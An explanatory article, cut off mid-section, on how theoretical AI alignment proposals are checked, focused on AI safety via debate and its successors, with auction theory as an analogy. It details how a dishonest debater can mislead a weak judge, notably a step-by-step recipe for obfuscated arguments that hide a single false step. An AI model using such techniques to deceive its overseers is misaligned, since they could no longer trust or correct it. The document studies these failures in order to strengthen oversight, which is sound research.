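# How theoretical AI alignment proposals are checked, refuted or dropped

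## What does it mean to check an alignment proposal that exists only on paper?

AI alignment is the research field that aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Designers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a target, such as a score in a game or the approval of human raters, and the training process adjusts the system until it does well on that target. A system can do well on the target and still do things nobody wanted. The field's founders worried most about this happening in systems more capable than their overseers.

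Between roughly 2014 and 2021, much of the work on AI alignment was theoretical because the systems it concerned did not exist. In 2014 the leading AI programs labelled photographs and played Atari games. A researcher with an idea for supervising a machine that reasons better than its supervisor had no such machine to test it on. Waiting for one seemed unwise because many in the field thought a mistake with a very capable system might be impossible to undo. So researchers wrote arguments, defined small games, proved theorems about idealised agents and ran programs in toy worlds of a few dozen squares. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have since made some of these ideas testable. Testing them is complicated because a single proposal usually contains several claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

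### Terms from reinforcement learning and game theory

Many of the proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation (called a *state*). The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones.

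*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 on entering the right-hand cell and nothing afterwards, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the agent tries to go right from the middle cell, it collects the reward with probability 0.8 and is still in the middle cell one step later with probability 0.2. The value V of the middle cell must therefore satisfy V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. The same reasoning puts the left-hand cell at about 0.86, and the optimal policy is to go right everywhere. This calculation involves no learning, so it identifies the best possible behaviour without establishing whether a particular training run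 finds it.

Game theory applies when each party's payoff depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

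Learning programs may also never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads at random half the time. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learning program that cannot randomise will cycle through the four combinations for as long as it trains. Game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistency condition, which doesn't guarantee that players will reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the end point of training. Garrido-Merchán attributes most of the confusion between the two fields to this difference.

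*Scalable oversight* means ways for weaker supervisors to judge the work of stronger AI systems. If human ratings supply the reward, training works only as well as the raters can tell good work from bad. Raters can judge a short summary of a familiar article fairly easily, but they have much more trouble with a program of fifty thousand lines or a mathematical proof outside their field. On such tasks, a system may earn high ratings for work that only looks right.

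### Four claims in one proposal

A proposal that starts from mathematics usually contains four claims. The *formal claim* is a theorem about a mathematical model. The *modelling claim* is that the model's assumptions hold for real people and real AI systems. The *learning claim* is that training will produce the behaviour that is optimal in theory. The *usefulness claim* is that the result would make a powerful AI system safer.

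Auctions show how these can differ, and economists have tested auctions with real bidders for decades. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey argued in 1961 that under this rule bidders should bid what the object is worth to them.

Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, illustrates the proof with a bidder who values the object at $40. If the highest rival bid is $30, bidding $40 wins the object for $30, a gain of $10. Bidding $50 gives the same result, while bidding $25 loses and forfeits the gain. If the highest rival bid is $45, bidding $40 loses and costs nothing, and the only way to win is to bid above $45 and pay more than the object is worth to the bidder. Whatever the rivals do, no other bid does better than the honest one, but another bid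 can do equally well. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has an example, with bids in steps of $10 million and ties going to the rival, in which a bidder with a value of $30 million does exactly as well by bidding $40 million.

No experiment with bidders could overturn this proof, but people do apply such theorems to mechanisms that lack the property. When Google began selling advertisements by auction, it wrongly announced that its format was strategy-proof, meaning that honest bidding is always a best response, and credited "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs, had earlier made the same mistake about its own algorithm. Li regards both as honest errors. The auction still filled advertising slots and the matching program still filled hospital posts, so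 a system can work well enough even when a formal claim about it is false.

The learning claim fails more often. John Kagel and colleagues ran the standard experiment in 1987, as Li recounts. They gave each laboratory subject a private dollar value for a virtual prize, paid the winner that value minus the price, and repeated the auction 30 times. The model's assumptions held by design, so the experiment tested only whether people would find the honest strategy. Mostly they did not. The price matched the theory's prediction, the second-highest value, in no more than 20 percent of the second-price auctions, and it was still far off after 30 rounds. Other subjects took part in ascending auctions, where the price climbs and bidders drop out one by one, and there the price matched the theory 76 percent of the time. The results differed even though Vickrey had argued that the two formats are logically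 the same, because the price at which a bidder drops out is equivalent to a sealed bid.

Li's explanation is that the two formats require different reasoning. When the price is $30, a bidder who values the item at $40 can see that staying in will at worst bring nothing, the same as quitting, without considering what anyone else might do. In the sealed format, the bidder has to work through the rivals' possible bids case by case, and may be tempted to bid $50 to improve the odds of winning, although the extra $10 changes the outcome only when winning brings a loss. Li built a formal criterion from this difference, so in this case a failed claim about learning led to a better theorem.

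The failure has persisted. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2021), subjects played a second-price auction with enforced rules, and only 28 percent of bids fell within one token of the bidder's true value, on a scale of 0 to 100. *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026) also reports systematic overbidding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) concluded more generally, in its background paper for that year's economics prize, that there is no compelling reason to expect behaviour to converge immediately to equilibrium.

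The modelling claim is also doubtful outside the laboratory, because Vickrey's argument assumes that the seller charges the second-highest bid, which the winner usually cannot see. Dianat and Freer retell the story of a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount of each mailed bid, even when the next bid was far lower. They then ran an experiment in which subjects played the seller and could set any price up to the winning bid. In theory, selfish sellers charge the full winning bid, and bidders who foresee this offer half their value, as they would in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. Bids actually averaged about 83 percent of value, and sellers often overcharged, but typically by less than they could have. The model with a purely selfish seller was therefore wrong too, because it overstated how much sellers would overcharge. Sellers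 apparently held back because they disliked breaking the stated rules; when Dianat and Freer removed the rules, behaviour moved towards the prediction.

Another assumption is that each name belongs to a separate bidder. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) cites an estimate that 22 percent of listings in a sample of eBay Motors auctions contained shill bids, which are bids under false names. Buyers can also bid under false names. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example with the multi-object version of the second-price rule, in which each winner pays the loss their presence causes to the other bidders. One bidder will pay 2 for objects A and B together and nothing for either alone. A rival values the pair at only 1. With honest bids, the first bidder gets both objects and pays 1. But if the rival bids 2 for A under one name and 2 for B under another, the two names win both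 objects and pay nothing. Without either name, the best allocation among the remaining bidders would be worth 2, which is what the other name already gets, so neither name appears to cause the others a loss. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover a person bidding under two names.

Finally, even if everything else holds, the result can still disappoint whoever commissioned it. New Zealand's government sold radio spectrum by second-price auctions in 1990 and raised $36 million against a projected $250 million, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). On one licence the high bid was $100,000 and the second-highest was $6, so the winner paid $6. Part of the trouble was a modelling failure. The government auctioned many licences simultaneously, and a bidder who wants only one of several similar licences then has no simple honest strategy.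 The $6 licence is a clearer example because there was no minimum price, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes, and with bids that far apart the rule would have produced the same price if everyone had bid honestly. The theorem is about honest bids, but the government also wanted revenue.

In alignment, an AI system in training takes the place of the bidder, and the reward takes the place of the auction rules. An economist who doubts a learning claim can test it on students and have an answer within weeks. An alignment researcher in 2018 could check a proof and perhaps run a toy version, but the modelling and learning claims concerned systems that were years away, and the usefulness claim depended on both. It was therefore easy to become more confident in these claims just because the theorem was sound.

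### What can become of a proposal

A proposal is *confirmed within its model* when its proof holds, or when it performs as predicted in a setting built to match its assumptions. The ascending auction in Kagel's laboratory largely meets that standard. A proposal is *refuted* when someone shows that one of its claims is false, whether by a counterexample, a gap in the proof or an experiment. It matters which claim is false, because an experiment that refutes the learning claim does not refute the theorem.

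*Absorbed* proposals are used within other methods, often under another name. This happened to the second-price rule in spectrum sales. In 2008 Britain adopted a format called the combinatorial clock auction, and many other countries followed. The format lets companies bid on packages of licences and uses a version of the second-price rule to set what winners pay. According to the Academy's paper, however, honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy in this format. The original rule's guarantee was lost, which is a reason to be careful when citing later use of a method as support for the original theory.

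A proposal is *dropped* when people stop working on it although nobody has shown it to be false. New Zealand, for example, abandoned second-price auctions for spectrum in 1991, though nobody had found an error in Vickrey's proof. Researchers change jobs, funding goes elsewhere, a rival approach gives quicker results, or the next step needs a system that no one has built. These may be good reasons to stop, but they are weak evidence about whether the idea was right. A refutation also gives outsiders something to examine, such as a counterexample or a data set, whereas a dropped proposal often leaves them only a final paper. Treating a dropped proposal as refuted risks discarding something that would work on today's systems. It is also a mistake to treat a proposal as credible just because no one has tried to refute it.

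Five proposals from the theoretical period are documented well enough to trace. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, whose verdict is the reward. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of the current model, then repeats the step with the new model. Impact measures score how much an action changes the world or an agent's options, so that designers can subtract the score from the reward as a penalty. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of when a robot does better by letting a person switch it off. The power-seeking theorems concern the share of possible reward functions for which the optimal policy keeps options open.

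## How was debate supposed to work, and what broke its first version?

A person who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether one objection to it is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposes a training method based on that possibility. The paper ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest ones, such as labelling a photograph. For harder tasks, such as making an oddly shaped simulated robot do a backflip, a person can judge the result but not perform the task. Harder still are questions whose answers may contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice without help from a system that points them out. That system's criticisms may also be mistaken, so they need criticism too, and so on. A debate continues this exchange until the judge has something simple enough to decide.

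### The game

Two agents, in practice copies of one model, receive a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most useful true information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both train to win, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves. Nobody assigns either agent a false position, and both may give the same answer. After training, designers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because the model should have learned to give answers it could defend in a debate.

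The method depends on the assumption that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues stated this openly and called it an empirical matter. If the assumption held, they hoped that both agents would tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, that self-play would get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. The assumption is a modelling claim about human judges, and the hope about self-play is a claim about learning.

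"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would favour Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which puts her ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

These four statements are one path through a large tree of possible arguments. The judge never hears the other branches, which concern Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and the merits of Hawaii. The judge can ignore them because Alice wanted to win and would have used a better objection to Bali than the passport if Alice had known one. The failure of the passport objection is therefore evidence against the objections Alice left out. Alice would also lose by switching to Hawaii halfway through, since that concedes that Bali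 beats Alaska. Beth Barnes, who later ran OpenAI's debate experiments, pointed out in an interview with Filan (2021) that a transcript need not be convincing by itself. It supports the winning answer only if we assume that both sides played well.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues supported the bet with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. A *polynomial-time* program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Doubling the length might multiply the time by eight, whereas in an exponential-time program each extra digit can double it. The class *NP* contains the problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check, even if finding the proof is very hard. For example, a completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. *PSPACE*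 contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a Go position under a turn limit. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

In the analogy, a polynomial-time program H that never makes mistakes replaces the human judge. If one agent offers evidence x and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that H accepts whatever y the opponent chooses?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front. By a standard theorem, these alternating statements can express every problem in PSPACE, provided the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob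 does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. So every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge for which best play in debate gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers of up to 100 binary digits, far too many for the judge to examine. Alice states how many of them are prime and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the counts for the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds a single number remains. The judge checks the addition in each round and tests whether the last number is prime.

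*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. To support this, the debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4. The honest debater challenges this second claim. The dishonest debater then has to claim that there are 2 primes from 6 to 10, and the judge can see that 7 is the only one.

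At each step the honest debater has to know which half is false. This is easy with 20 numbers, but with 10<sup>30</sup> it takes either an enormous computation or a clever shortcut. The proof assumes the debater can do it, because it gives both agents unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, said the complexity results were only analogies, and asked for more refined models.

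### Handwritten digits and six pixels

The 2018 proposal came with one small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-blank pixels, chosen at random. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. The winner was the player whose digit the judge rated more likely.

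In the main version, the liar had to name the false digit before play began. Irving and colleagues ran games for all nine possible lies on each image and counted a win for the honest player only if every lie failed. They also tried a version where the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to switch | Honest wins, liar committed |
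|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player had an advantage in both versions. Forcing the liar to commit produced about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds of it with four. The lies that still worked were mostly false 8s and 9s, probably because the players could reveal only non-blank pixels. An honest player couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

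The experiment left most of the proposal untested. The players were untrained and chose each pixel with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations and consulted the judge's network directly. The results therefore show what happens under something close to best play, but not whether training would produce such play. The players knew more than the judge but did not reason any better, and their evidence could not be false or vague. With only six moves in the game, the honest player also had a fair chance of finding the right reply by search, which it would not have in a very large argument.

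Irving and colleagues also played an informal version of the game with people. The judge had to decide whether an unseen photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. An honest debater might point to the cat's green eye. If the liar called it a blade of grass, they had to explain why there was no green above or below it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal tests to others.

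### The experiments with people

A team at OpenAI studied debate with human debaters in the second half of 2019. A physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson has much the same incentives as a model trained on human ratings, so rules that got honest answers from human experts might also work for models. If human experts could win by lying under those rules, a very capable model probably could too.

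Debaters who knew some physics argued in front of judges who knew little. They debated puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one.

Barnes and colleagues originally planned to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read no debate, or only a single explanation. But the workers rushed. The team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a tougher standard. Judges should find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, and everyone involved should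 feel that the liar had been at a basic disadvantage. This standard was also quicker to measure, because one reliable way of winning dishonestly was enough to show that a rule needed changing.

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters could escape difficult questions by evading them. One avoided saying whether the water level depended on the density of the ice by pretending not to understand the question and asking a new one. The team responded by splitting debates into rounds. In each round, debaters supported their answers with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute. When dishonest debaters assembled true claims that only seemed to support a false answer, the team let debaters also dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

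Somebody still had to choose which dispute to pursue. Barnes explained to Filan that a layperson listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation is sound, but the physicists know. Choosing between the debaters at random let a liar return to the same question indefinitely. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who has seen a real mistake wins the points back by exposing it, while a liar who uses the right to look for a mistake that isn't there loses points every round.

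Ambiguity helped liars more when disputes were narrower. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The liar switched to whichever meaning supported the claim being challenged, and the character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the switch to a judge new to the subject.

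The answer was *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. Asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy can't tell which meaning will be convenient. If it picks one, the honest debater attacks the claim that meaning makes false. If it answers at random, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. Humans can't be copied this way, so the team had to imitate the rule. In one version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions.

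Barnes told Filan that the idea of cross-examination came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Besides solving a practical problem, cross-examination strengthened the theorem. The 2018 game cannot handle a computation whose intermediate states are too long to write into the transcript, because a liar can describe a state vaguely and fill in the details later. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask for any single detail, so the liar has to settle on the entire record at the start. Barnes and colleagues found that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. They also suspected that the new game had no equilibrium, because a debater has to coordinate with some copies of itself while remaining unpredictable to others. This could make training difficult.

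By August 2020 the team wanted stronger dishonest debaters. Barnes's post *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for volunteers who knew physics well, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed they could win dishonestly. It also offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour. Judges had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, they had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected careful readers who were weak in physics.

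### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

An early sign of deeper trouble came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a plausible argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that one pipe squirted farther. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

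An *obfuscated argument* is a large argument with only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments on purpose.

They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a liar wants to defend a false claim F. The liar picks some statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

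1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If A is true, the error is in the second, because F is false. If A is false, the error is in the first, and the second counts as true by the conventions of logic. The honest debater knows that there is an error but has only a 50% chance of picking it. The liar can then defend each assertion in the same way. To support A, for example, the liar picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that conditional holds, then A". Doing this for both assertions gives four new ones, and the one false assertion is equally likely to be any of them.

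After ten such splits there are 1,024 final assertions, and 1,023 of them are true. An honest debater who knew where the error was could steer the judge to it in ten choices. One who has to guess at every split will find it in about one debate in a thousand and lose the rest. With twenty splits, the chance falls below one in a million. Even if eight of the 1,024 assertions were false, the guesser's chance would be less than 1 percent.

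Checking several branches doesn't help much either. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,024-part argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If the judge checks one part at random and finds it correct, the probability of an error falls from 50 percent to 49.98 percent. After 100 correct parts, it is still about 47 percent. Random checks work much better when a conclusion can survive a few errors and fails only if, say, a tenth of the parts are wrong. If that many are wrong, 22 checks have a 90 percent chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or if its conclusion would be right unless the argument had many flaws.

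A less abstract example from cryptography is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test proves that it isn't prime without revealing the factors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a liar can argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into many ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. With 1,000 ranges, at least 998 of the claims are true. An honest debater who could reliably identify the false ones would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that errors in a proof of the fast test are much easier to find than factors are. They worried that an honest debater would have no similar explanation to offer against obfuscated arguments about physics. They could construct such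 an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

The obvious remedy, banning long arguments in which every step has to hold, would also rule out many honest arguments. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for their physics questions, less than half of an argument tree already contained about 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was roughly 100 percent against 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics. If 30 steps all have to hold and each is independently 98 percent likely, the conclusion is only about 55 percent likely. A liar can therefore attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain an error somewhere, and to the judge this looks almost the same as an honest debater saying so about an unsound argument.

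Experts may be unable to help because their reasons for a belief often aren't arguments that a layperson could check. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have gone wrong on dozens of earlier problems. That is a good reason, but to convey it step by step, the physicist would have to go through all those problems.

### Which claim failed

The theorem still holds, because an honest debater with unlimited computing power can find the false assertion among the 1,024, or the million. The assumption that failed was that real debaters are enough like unlimited ones for the result to carry over. Irving and colleagues, who had never expected unlimited debaters, hoped that a trained model's intuitions would lead it to the flaw in an argument too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was overly optimistic. For debaters limited to polynomial time,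 they put the reach of debate at a much smaller class called *MA*, in which one party provides a proof of manageable length and the judge checks it with the help of some random choices. For problems in that class, the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human check every step.

Irving and others had raised the general worry years before the experiments, pointing out that best play might require impossible amounts of computation. The debates with people added evidence that a liar could exploit this on ordinary questions about icebergs and train tracks, with no cryptography involved. That evidence consists of worked examples, and Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. The team had written a number of these arguments and judged from reading them that a practised liar could produce them at will, but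 Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

Examples can still seriously weaken a claim as general as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Of the five proposals, debate is the clearest case of people correcting a theory with a cheap experiment. The team needed a book of puzzles, a web page, some contractors and about a year, when no language model could have played the game well. The earlier pixel experiment used machines and produced precise percentages, but it could not have revealed the problem because its arguments were only six pixels long.

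By April 2021, Barnes had concluded that changing the rules would not fix this problem and that debate would need a separate method for checking what models learn from data, and had stopped working on debate. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed rules that remove the advantage of obfuscation, although honest debaters can be sure of winning only if their arguments are stable. Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020.

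## What does a proof about debate settle, and what does machine checking add?

The 2018 theorem about debate assumed that honest debaters have unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments showed how much depended on that assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed it. In the paper's protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far fewer. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater and the judge.

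### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The theory treats a task as a program, M, that can send questions to an *oracle*, O, a black box that returns answers and represents human judgement. For example, M might be a plan for checking a contract that puts a question to a lawyer at each clause. Computer scientists already knew ways for a weak computer to check the work of a single powerful one, but the best-known methods fail when the work depends on a black box, such as a lawyer's judgement, whose source code isn't available. Adding a second debater avoids this problem.

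Suppose first that people always answer the same question in the same way. Alice writes out all T steps of M's work. Bob points to one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs a fixed number of human answers, however long the contract is.

In practice people disagree, so the main theorem treats each answer as random. This gives a dishonest Alice a new opportunity. Misstating each of T probabilities by about 1/T is too small a change to notice at any one step, but the changes can add up to a different result. The theorem therefore covers only programs that aren't too sensitive to such changes. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

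|P(M<sup>O</sup>(x) = 1) − P(M<sup>O′</sup>(x) = 1)| < K × max<sub>z</sub> |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|.

Here 1 means "yes" and z ranges over the questions M could ask. If replacing O with O′ changes the chance of a "yes" by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that M ends with "yes" changes by less than K points. A program that asks T questions and ends with "yes" only if every answer is "yes" can have a K close to T.

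Now suppose a K-Lipschitz program answers every question in some class correctly with probability above 2/3, in T steps, using oracle questions of length l. The main theorem guarantees a debate protocol with cross-examination that has these properties:

- *Completeness*: if the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: if the right answer is "no", an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to 2/5, whatever Alice does.
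- The honest debaters need on the order of K²T log T steps. The judge needs on the order of K² + l log T steps and K² human answers.

Repeating the debate widens the gap between 3/5 and 2/5. A debater who wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins the majority of 101 debates about 98 percent of the time. How much work the judge saves depends on K. If T is 10,000 and K is 2, then K² is 4, but if K is 100, then K² is also 10,000 and the judge might as well check every step. A fixed number of human answers can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants low, so a practical version could probably use far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

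Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to collect the published trials, discard those with clearly flawed methods, and combine the rest. Alice carries out the plan and quotes the relevant text for each decision. For each discarded trial, Alice must also estimate how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

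The protocol requires Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano said that debate between limited debaters could settle problems up to the class MA, in which one party supplies a proof of manageable length. The 2023 theorem shows that debate can settle problems in the version of this class that includes human judgement, provided K is small. Debate still can't settle a claim that rests only on intuition, such as a physicist's hunch.

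### The Lean version

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a Lean version of the main theorem. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The main purpose of the formalization was to learn the current version of Lean.

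In the Lean code, Alice gives a probability for the next bit of the computation and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the program draws the bit at random with that probability. If he rejects, a third player, Vera, decides the debate. Lean checked that an honest Alice or an honest Bob wins often enough against any opponent, and it checked how many oracle questions each player asks.

The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains how the Lean version differs from the paper. The Lean version leaves out space complexity, the amount of memory the players need. It measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle and ignores the players' other computation. It also changes the definition of a Lipschitz machine. The paper fixes the oracle O and requires the inequality to hold for every other oracle and every input. The Lean version also fixes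 the input, so the inequality must hold only across other oracles. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because a program that fails the inequality on one input keeps the guarantee on the inputs where the inequality holds.

The paper and the Lean version also use different sources of randomness. In the paper, each debater gets a random number from an isolated copy of the other, and the sum of the two numbers determines the next bit, so neither side can bias it. The Lean version assumes a trusted random source, so this part of the protocol is proved only on paper. The constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean.

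Machine checking thus made the formal claim, exactly as stated in the file, about as certain as mathematics gets. It added no support for the modelling claim, which requires real tasks to have a small K and AI debaters to predict human answers well enough to stand in for the oracle.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate returns to the 2018 idea of following one branch of an argument that nobody writes out in full, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake. In the 2025 version by Brown-Cohen and Irving, each round has four steps:

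1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says that its probability is too high, too low or correct.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim in the next round.

In round k, the judge compares Bob's new probabilities with the one Bob gave earlier for the claim they support. If Alice called the earlier probability correct, nobody scores. Otherwise, Alice gains r<sup>k</sup> points if the probabilities are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, and loses r<sup>k</sup> points if they are not. The number r must be greater than 2. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true and scores Bob's probability against that decision. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

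With r = 3, three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27 points. Suppose Alice defends a true claim and Bob falsely calls it improbable. Bob can keep up the lie by giving the subclaims low probabilities too, since these fit the first estimate. Alice loses 3 points, then 9 more when Bob does it again. In the last round, the judge sees that the remaining claim is true, so Alice gains 27 points and finishes 15 ahead. If Bob had returned to the truth in the second round, the new probabilities would have contradicted the first estimate, and Alice would have finished only 6 points ahead. Each round is worth more than all the earlier ones together, so the longer Bob lies, the more points he loses by.

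Now suppose Alice is the liar and uses an obfuscated argument, splitting a false claim into ten subclaims. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every subclaim a 90 percent probability of being true and the main claim still zero. In the paper's full scoring rule, payments are proportional to the size of Bob's error. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 of it the tenth time, averaging zero. Saying it is too high does no better. To win, the liar has to find the false subclaim, as the honest side had to in the 2020 game.

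### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob could give the same answer if all ten subclaims were true. The verdict on the main claim would then be completely wrong, but each estimate would be off by only 0.1. If this happens again in the next two rounds, the error falls to 0.01 and then 0.001. The stakes only triple each time, so an honest Alice earns almost nothing for exposing the lie. Honest debaters therefore need *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of a wrong conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

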